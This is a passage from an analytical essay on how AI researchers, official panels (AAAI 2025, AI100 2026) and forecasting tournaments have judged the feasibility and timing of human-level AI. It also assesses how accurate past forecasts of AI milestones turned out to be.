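These figures are far smaller than the 16.5% and 4.1% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, or the quarter of Etzioni's fellows. Some of the difference is surely due to the format. It's easier to tick a box marked "never" than to write the word where the form expects a number, and a sceptic might well have typed 1,000 or left the question blank. People who were asked for probabilities had no way to answer "never" except to put 0% for every period. For occupations, at least 15% of them put 0% even for the next 50 years, which could mean "impossible" or "not in my lifetime".

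For tasks, though, open scepticism was rare whether respondents gave years or probabilities. At least 85% of those who gave years thought HLMI was 90% likely within a century, and at least 85% of those who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at 10% or more. Few respondents seem to have thought HLMI was impossible.

Respondents disagreed widely about the date. Even without the earliest and latest 15% of answers, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 2073, and the chance they gave it of arriving within 40 years ranged from 10% to 95%. On the question about occupations, Adamczewski found that individual respondents' probability curves form two clusters by 2080, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so the average can be 50% even when hardly anybody thinks the chance is 50%.

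The published graphs make it easy to miss how much respondents differed, because the narrow shaded band around the average shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. The band got narrower in 2023 only because more people answered. The respondents themselves may not have realised how much they differed. When the survey asked whether their own dates for HLMI differed from those of a typical colleague, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot".

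### Who replies

The response rate was 15%, and the other 85% could have quite different opinions. People who are worried or excited about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future.

Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered $50 and sent several reminders so that people who found the subject boring would have a reason to reply. According to AI Impacts, a survey sent to this many people usually gets a response from about 10%. Few people left after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey.

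The team also looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply than average, but neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the date people gave for HLMI. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and were a little less likely to respond, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

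A few enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the results. AI Impacts admits that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The median probability given for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both overall and among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of such machines.

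The opposite problem is harder to rule out and matters more for feasibility. People who think human-level AI is a silly idea may delete the e-mail. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only twelve explained, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of this kind of research. From this and similar hints, AI Impacts guesses that at most about 10% of those who don't reply have reasons connected with their opinions. If that's right, and every one of them thinks HLMI is impossible, they would still be less than a tenth of the researchers contacted. But a guess based on so little evidence could easily be wrong.

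Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the surveys, and some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants results that please them. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of that money paying respondents to get a less biased sample. That reply seems fair, and the data are public, so critics can redo the analysis.

### Curves that miss the points

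Adamczewski redid the analysis and found a fault. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. When the fit is bad, the method that Grace and her colleagues used tends to match two answers and ignore the third. One respondent put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in several thousand. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

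Adamczewski tried curves that go through all three points, and the combined dates hardly changed. AI Impacts plans to use his code in future rounds anyway.

How the individual forecasts are combined matters more. For each year, Grace and her colleagues take the mean of everybody's probabilities, and Adamczewski takes the median. The median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, because extreme answers have little effect on it. That is sensible if the people who gave those answers are overconfident, but if a few of them are right that full automation is very far off, the median gives too little weight to their forecasts. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

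### Guesses by people who don't forecast

A last criticism is that AI researchers have little practice in forecasting. Grace and her colleagues agree, and add that experts on a subject often predict it badly. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) needed to give only their "current best guesses", and the whole survey took about a quarter of an hour, which is too little time for a careful forecast of the automation of all human labour.

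They defend the exercise partly by pointing out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good. Averaging only cancels out independent errors, though, and the framing effects suggest that respondents make the same mistakes. If the form of the question can move the point of even odds from 20 years away to 40, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind before they saw it. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". Shared errors may also have made the dates too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that AI experts underestimated progress over the 18 months before October 2026.

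AI Impacts has a better defence, which doesn't depend on the dates being accurate. The surveys disprove the common, reassuring assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about it. A typical respondent saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These opinions are evidence about the field even if the respondents are poor forecasters. The same goes for their views on feasibility. A researcher who answers "20 years" on one form and would have answered "40 years" on the other doesn't know when HLMI will arrive, but doesn't say on either form that it's impossible.

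## Official reports in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, AAAI, the society whose fellows had answered Etzioni's poll, published a guide to the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Several people behind the Stanford report of eight and a half years earlier helped write it, and the new report included a chapter on AGI. Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president during the work, chose 24 experienced researchers to write it with her. They held monthly calls from the summer of 2024 and met in person for one day in January. The report has 17 chapters, on topics from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics, some with extra contributors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Peter Norvig both contributed to the chapter on AGI.

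The new panel included Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Rodney Brooks and Milind Tambe, who had been on the 2016 study panel, and Eric Horvitz and Alan Mackworth, who had sat on the committee that commissioned it. Stuart Russell, the best-known critic of the 2016 report, was also a member.

A note at the front describes the findings as the opinions of the panel members, not of their employers. Rossi also wanted the views of the whole AAAI community, so the society ran a survey, which 475 people answered. Of these, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research lab. Around a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The report therefore combines text by a couple of dozen chosen experts with survey answers from volunteers.

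### What 76% of respondents doubted

Journalists picked up the report's finding that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The panel took this to suggest doubts about whether today's machine learning is enough for general intelligence.

That doubt is about current methods and leaves open whether human-level AI is possible at all, whether another method could reach it, and when.

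Imagine a respondent named Marta who gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within thirty years. If scaling fails, she thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will get there in the same period with a new method. Her overall probability of AGI within thirty years is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The 76% includes both Marta and her colleague Piet. Marta would tick "unlikely", although she thinks AGI by the mid-2050s is about twice as likely as not. Piet, who thinks a machine can never be intelligent, would tick "very unlikely".

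Other answers suggest that more of the respondents resemble Marta. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% said it was essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning, and 41.6% said it was valuable. People don't usually call it essential to work towards something they consider impossible, though a few may have valued it only as a source of ideas. The survey also asked what share of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit logic and rules, a system would need to reason at a human level, and 61.8% said at least half. Nobody knows how to measure such a share, but the answers show that many respondents thought scaling would leave out necessary logic and rules.

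They may well be right, but they also have a stake in the answer. The three chairs of the reasoning chapter wrote that the field should do more to communicate the success of formal reasoning techniques, and AAAI has always had many members who work on them. Someone who has spent a career on symbolic methods has reason to hope that bigger neural networks won't be enough, while an OpenAI employee has the opposite incentive. This is another guess about incentives, and the survey can't confirm it.

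The 76% figure also probably comes from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, and the embodied AI chapter includes a warning about the resulting bias. If the AGI questions were about as popular as those two topics, roughly 150 to 260 people answered them. Rossi's introduction also gives no response rate. Grace's team had 2,778 respondents in 2023 and checked how they differed from the people who hadn't replied, so her survey is much better evidence about the whole field.

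Finally, "current approaches" is vague. At the time of the survey, "scaling up" could have meant only training larger networks on more text, or it could also have included the newer reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. The chapter on reasoning treats these models as an active area of research. If a later reasoning model reached human level, some of the 76% would have to admit they were wrong, while others could say it had taken a new approach.

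### How the finding travelled

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers" who believed that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. This confuses the panel with the few hundred volunteers who answered the survey, and gives their answers the authority of a panel. "The wrong way" is also a stronger claim than "unlikely to be enough". A respondent could think that large neural networks will be half of a future AGI, and therefore that current work is useful but insufficient.

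The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, by contrast, is too narrow. The question covered all current approaches, including robots that learn by trial and error, so respondents were doubting more than language models. The article itself kept the broader wording.

Neither headline means that AGI is impossible. If anything, a wrong path implies that there is a right one. But a reader who forgets just the words "current approaches" could come away thinking that three-quarters of experts don't believe in AGI. Rossi had complained in her introduction that contradictory coverage of AI research blurs the line between what AI can do and what people think it can do, and the panel devoted a chapter to that problem.

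A second result, which van der Weij pointed out in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and only 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Van der Weij took this as a sign that there is no consensus on AGI as the main goal. That seems too mild, since 77% is fairly close to a consensus against it. The result doesn't show whether respondents think AGI is feasible, because someone who expects AGI by 2030 and fears it would choose the safer systems, and so would someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

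### "No intrinsic obstacles"

The plainest statement about whether human-level machines are possible is in the chapter on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot), chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia. The chapter concludes that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building intelligent embodied agents with "human-level performance or beyond".

An embodied agent that performs beyond human level is a superhuman robot, which the 2016 panel had called probably impossible. Less than nine years later, an official report came close to stating the opposite. Some of the same people were involved, including Mackworth, who was on the committee that commissioned the 2016 panel's report.

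Mackworth's chapter is skeptical of current methods. Mackworth argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that a system that only reads or watches videos can't learn how to act. Hubert Dreyfus might have said something similar, but Mackworth treats these limits as a research programme. According to the chapter, nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks". Someone with these opinions could consistently answer "unlikely" to the question about scaling and still think that human-level AI is possible, as Marta does.

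The sentence deserves the same suspicion as the one from 2016. It has no supporting argument, it appears in a chapter with a single chair, and it isn't among the chapter's main takeaways, so the other members may not have thought about it for long. But the words "so far" and "seem" make it more careful than the 2016 sentence, and it also needs less support. An expert who knows the field and is aware of no obstacles can say that none are known, but an expert who calls something probably impossible should be able to name an obstacle.

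### Why researchers avoided the subject

Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which includes a short history of why AI researchers seldom discussed machines more capable than people. The field had promised too much and then gone through several "winters", in which enthusiasm collapsed. Other computer scientists were often sceptical of the field. Before the recent success of neural networks, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

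This explanation is kinder than the tribalism Russell suspected in 2019, and it fits what Grosz and Stone wrote about wanting the first Stanford report to be sober. But it explains only why a panel would say nothing about superhuman machines, not why it would call them "probably impossible", which is also speculation about the future, and with no time limit. Perhaps the habit restrained only optimistic predictions, because the field had embarrassed itself with promises and a denial would have sounded cautious even when nobody had any evidence for it.

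Conitzer and Russell also wrote that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the suggestion that engineers could guide a leading AI system by telling it, in English, to respond as a wise and peaceful person would. By 2025 engineers were doing this. Conitzer and Russell called such methods "extremely brittle" and doubted that any of them was the right way to proceed.

The 2025 report's open research questions include what early signs might show that AI systems are escaping human control, what a failsafe AI would be, and whether anyone can prove that a neural network meets a safety requirement. The 2016 panel had not asked for research on keeping control of machines more capable than people. The 2025 report proposes such research while also recording widespread doubts about current methods. So doubt doesn't have to displace safety research, at least when it is confined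 to current methods. The AAAI panel of 2009 was also sceptical and asked for more research.

The survey is less clear on this. About 72% of respondents to the questions on ethics and safety wanted technical research, 61% wanted regulation, and 58% were concerned that research on AI ethics lacked resources. (Probably 160 people answered, since most of the published percentages fit a group of that size.) But their top concerns were misinformation, privacy and responsibility, which all arise with existing systems, so wanting more technical research doesn't necessarily mean wanting research on how to control a superintelligence. Slightly more than half thought that people who study present harms and those who study long-term risks should coordinate better.

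### AI100 in 2021 and 2026

Stanford's AI100 project published its second report in September 2021, from a panel led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown. The first report had examined eight areas of city life. The second also covered the main dangers of AI, its public image and the future of the field. In the announcement from Brown University (2021), Stone said that the AI100 reports were unusual because their writers were "AI insiders", people who create AI algorithms or study their influence on society for a living.

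OpenAI launched ChatGPT fourteen months later. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, which AI100 published on 10 November 2026, covers the five years in which this kind of AI spread. The standing committee, whose members come from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields, again recruited the authors, according to AI100. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto chairs the committee. It chose Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, to lead a panel of twelve that included Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, 2026). Three other members work in Germany (idw, *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat*, 2026).

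These twelve people were not elected and did not poll their colleagues, so they can claim to speak only for themselves, though a committee trusted their judgement. According to Grosz and Stone, the first report was intended only as a "catalyst" for conversations about AI, but governments went on to use it.

The 2025 and 2026 reports aren't independent of each other either. Wooldridge was on the AAAI panel, and Norvig contributed to its chapter on AGI. An official who is reassured that two groups of experts reached the same conclusion is partly counting the same people twice.

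Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is about scaling, the subject of the AAAI survey's best-known question. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but thinks data and computing power are now running short, so the leading companies are turning to models that reason for longer. Constantin adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models.

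The headline that scaling is "running out of road" also doesn't mean the panel thinks AI is about to stop improving. In its last takeaway, the panel describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented and warns that the next five should surprise people just as much if that pace continues. Artists, mathematicians and programmers had all thought their work was out of AI's reach, and according to idw, the panel thinks other fields where people believe they are immune will probably change fundamentally before long.

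The panel says that few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be today. The previous panel seems not to have predicted it either. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk on the new report, in which Wooldridge would revisit the predictions of 2021 and discuss why "the field's own insiders" underestimated how far people could get by scaling the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

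This counts against Stone's suggestion that insiders are especially worth listening to, at least about the future. It also counts a little against the view of the 76%, most of whom were insiders too and doubted scaling less than four years after other insiders had underestimated it. But they could have learned from that mistake, and the shortage of data may be a real barrier that didn't matter in 2021. Later events don't decisively favour either side. Todd found that AI experts again underestimated progress over the following year and a half, but some of that progress came from the reasoning models, which may or may not count as scaling.

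### Whether the 2016 remark still stands

According to the tenth takeaway, "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Some of AI100's authors once saw them that way. The 2016 panel contrasted real AI with the robots in films, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI was still science fiction. Constantin quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

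None of the twelve takeaways mentions superhuman machines or addresses whether anyone could build them, so this isn't a retraction. The dangers they list include cyberattacks, military AI and faked recordings, which a person could worry about while believing that superhuman machines are impossible. The arrival of general-purpose tools removes the 2016 panel's best reason for confidence, which was that existing systems were narrow, but it doesn't show that machines can surpass people at everything.

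It seems that AI100 did not address the remark or withdraw it. The project's method makes such an omission easy, because each panel returns to a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with the previous panel's. The 2026 panel compared its answers with those from 2021, so the remark, which dates from 2016, was outside the comparison.

A hundred-year study is meant to show later readers how expert opinion changed and why, so leaving an outdated remark uncorrected matters even if the remark eventually loses its influence. At the moment, those readers would find one official panel saying in 2016 that superhuman machines were probably impossible and another saying ten years later that science-fiction risks were emerging, with no explanation for the change. Each new panel could fix this by including a short list of earlier statements that no longer hold, which would take perhaps an afternoon.

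A Financial Times article about the 2026 AI100 report, as Stanford HAI summarises it, presents the report's authors as arguing that the deployment of AI is a collective choice and not a technological inevitability. Readers could mistake this for a denial that human-level AI is possible. Van Rooij and her colleagues also objected to companies that call AGI inevitable, but they went on to argue that no realistic amount of training could produce it. The AI100 authors' point is nearly the reverse, because society has to choose what to do with a technology only if somebody can build it.

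### Companies that have set a date

Some organisations treat human-level AI as feasible and plan to build it. OpenAI, whose charter is about AGI, said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A company could announce such a target for publicity, but its managers would be unlikely to spend large sums on a machine they thought impossible. The target assumes that the machine is possible, that the company can find a way to build it, and that about eighteen months is enough time. The AAAI and AI100 panels made no claim that specific.

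An automated AI researcher would be narrower than human-level AI. It could design and run experiments on neural networks without being able to teach a class or run a hospital ward. Yet the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected it to arrive later than HLMI. Their combined date for HLMI was 2047, so their date for automating AI researchers was at least 19 years after OpenAI's. Some of that gap reflects developments since 2023, and some must come from definitions, because OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as an automated researcher.

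A target like this reflects the views of the managers who set it. Their staff may disagree, and outside researchers had no say. The managers also have reason to sound confident to investors. But they have seen unreleased systems, and they will lose money and credibility if they are badly wrong, while a panel member whose doubts prove mistaken loses little. Company leaders also have a fairly good recent record. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's target, which is a big assumption, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

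OpenAI's target conflicts less with the AAAI survey than it seems to. Most respondents (76%) thought that AGI would take more than scaling up current methods. If OpenAI can build an automated AI researcher with current methods, it could use that system to look for the new methods AGI would need.

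## How well experts have forecast AI milestones

In March 2028, anyone will be able to check whether OpenAI met its target. People have predicted when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to judge roughly how accurate the forecasters were.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Three years later the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as saying it would take three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

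Simon and Newell were right about what was possible, but their dates were all decades too early. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and computers have since proved important theorems. A critic who had said in 1958 that a machine would never be champion would have looked like the better forecaster from 1968 until 1997.

Some early forecasters were more careful. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1985 estimate by Ray Solomonoff, who allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of intelligence and another ten or fifteen for a machine that could nearly match people in some technical professions. That gives a range of 1996 to 2050. In 1988 David Waltz expected powerful enough hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. Histories of AI seldom quote these two forecasts, presumably because neither looks clearly wrong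 yet.

Experts also made confident errors in the other direction. In a talk on AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute paired the Dartmouth conference, where he said researchers expected a few months' work to produce something close to AGI, with Hubert Dreyfus's claim nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong was a little unfair to the conference, since its proposal had promised only a "significant advance".

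### Ninety-five predicted dates

Famous quotations are a poor sample of AI predictions because people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database that two Singularity Institute researchers had built by searching the literature back to 1950. It held 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster had given a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a collection of expert opinions with their median, so a poll of dozens of people could have the same weight as one remark in a magazine.

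The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about why such predictions are bad. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This was wrong, or at least rare, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its end. The other theory is that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away, which is near enough to seem important but far enough that nobody will hold them to the prediction. The evidence fit this theory better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise did not improve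 the predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala had some reason to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat the same kind of task and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or steady work, from insight. A manager can guess roughly when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, because the solution depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

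The comparison of experts with amateurs was based on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the database recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry for the method was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or an outsider's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same as the number of supposed experts. As a result, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and four other people were counted as both experts and amateurs, and Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

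Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Some of these groups were tiny, so the percentages are rough. They do undermine the claim that researchers and amateurs guess in the same way, but they don't show that AI researchers forecast well.

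The twenty-year habit mostly survives the correction, though I would put less weight on it than people usually do.

Polls include people who have little reason to publish a prediction, such as those who expect human-level AI in 150 years. The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Old predictions are also bound to look too early, because in 2012 the only ones that could be checked were those whose dates had passed, such as 1990, and all of them had failed.

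The open question for Sarma and colleagues is whether the recent move towards earlier dates reflects real learning or the old habit of predicting AI a fixed number of years away. Habit alone should make the predicted year about one year later every year. In Grace's surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence instead moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. That looks like a response to evidence, although the new date was 24 years away, back inside the traditional range.

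### Milestones with an answer

Forecasts of narrower events are easier to check. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues cited a long study that found political experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. But they noted that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been surprisingly regular over long periods, and that their own respondents expected many milestones within ten years, which would allow those forecasts to be tested.

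The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events and judged them "just right" overall, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Researchers had expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and it was doing so in 2022. They had also expected machines to fold laundry and beat people at the video game Angry Birds within a few years, but neither had happened. But on language models alone, the blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

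Forecasts for mathematics were much further off. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 round of Grace's survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years after that survey round.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, allows a comparison between different kinds of forecaster. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the AI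 outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
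| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but their lead may owe something to a general optimism about technology. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate technology questions, where this made their forecasts less accurate. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The specialists' forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

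Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

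### The LEAP panel

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gave 2050 as its median date for AGI in spring 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 experts as the sort of people policymakers would consult. About 40% are computer scientists, and the rest come from policy, industry and economics. They answer a new set of questions most months, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

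In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. According to Todd, AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

A later question was about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published a new result while the survey was still open, and Todd notes that AI had already reached three hours in April. The superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030,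 so the superforecasters' pessimism in 2022 wasn't permanent.

Murphy and colleagues also report that the average expert gave a 28% chance to "slow" progress by the end of 2030 and 23% to "rapid" progress. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. That was out of date in mathematics by October 2026, but the scenario's prediction that household robots will unload a dishwasher more slowly than most people may hold up better. The percentages are ambiguous because the question asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030. An expert certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

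Forecasts over a single year have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The median of a group's forecasts can be accurate even when individual forecasters are badly overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to various questions about AI. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Over many questions, about 90% of well-calibrated respondents' ranges should contain the answers, so Carlini could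 see that the respondents were overconfident before knowing any results.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and six were unsolved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10%, 20% and 60% from 277 experts. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said at most 30%.

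OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared a year later, but under the question's terms the answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

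In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute won't consider a problem solved until two years after the solution is published, and only if mathematicians generally accept it. The wait for the one prize it had awarded was about seven years. A seven-year wait from 2026 would still end well before 2040, so it's reasonable to mark the 2040 question provisionally as a "yes".

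The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better:

- A forecast of 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036.
- A forecast of 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

An uninformed forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the 30% forecast did worse than a coin toss and the 81% forecast did much better. If the answer had been "no", the 30% forecast would have scored 0.09 and the 81% forecast 0.656.

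This is only weak evidence about who is the better forecaster, because events to which a perfectly calibrated person gives a 30% chance still happen three times in ten. If one panelist gave the outcome an 81% chance and another gave it 30%, it was 2.7 times as likely on the first one's view (0.81 / 0.30). If you had thought either was equally likely to have the right probability, you should now be about 73% confident in the first. Ten questions with the same result would settle the matter if they were independent, but questions about AI progress mostly aren't, because one unexpectedly good method can raise every score at once.

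Answers to the 2040 question also don't show how surprised the experts were, since a panelist could have said 81% while expecting nothing before 2038. The 2027 question is more informative but harder to score. If the proof itself counts, the median expert's 10% scores 0.81, which is terrible. If the Clay Institute has to finish its process first, the answer will be "no" and the same 10% scores an excellent 0.01. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 80% for 2040. The question requires only "credible reports" that a solution exists, so an early statement from the institute might be enough. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only the institute may interpret its prize rules, but the Forecasting Research Institute has to interpret the question.

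The panelists' reasons are more useful than their scores. Many with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis's January 2025 statement that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, though OpenAI published the proof. Many with low forecasts thought that language models could only recombine known techniques and that a solution would need an entirely new design. That view of what current methods could do was a poor guide to what happened. Others relied on history, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a sensible starting point, but the rate came from people working without much help from machines.

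### Eighteen months, marked by one writer

Todd's October 2026 comparison, the widest recent one, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress by even more than AI researchers did. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario famous for predicting fast progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

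Todd also assessed his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for every group on the panel, but AI reached 53% a year early. He gave a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted a solution. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

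One of Todd's explanations is that early progress on many tests comes in doublings, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points each period will predict 10% after three more periods, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 32%. The error is small at first and grows quickly, which could help explain why forecasts for one year ahead did so much better than forecasts for 2030.

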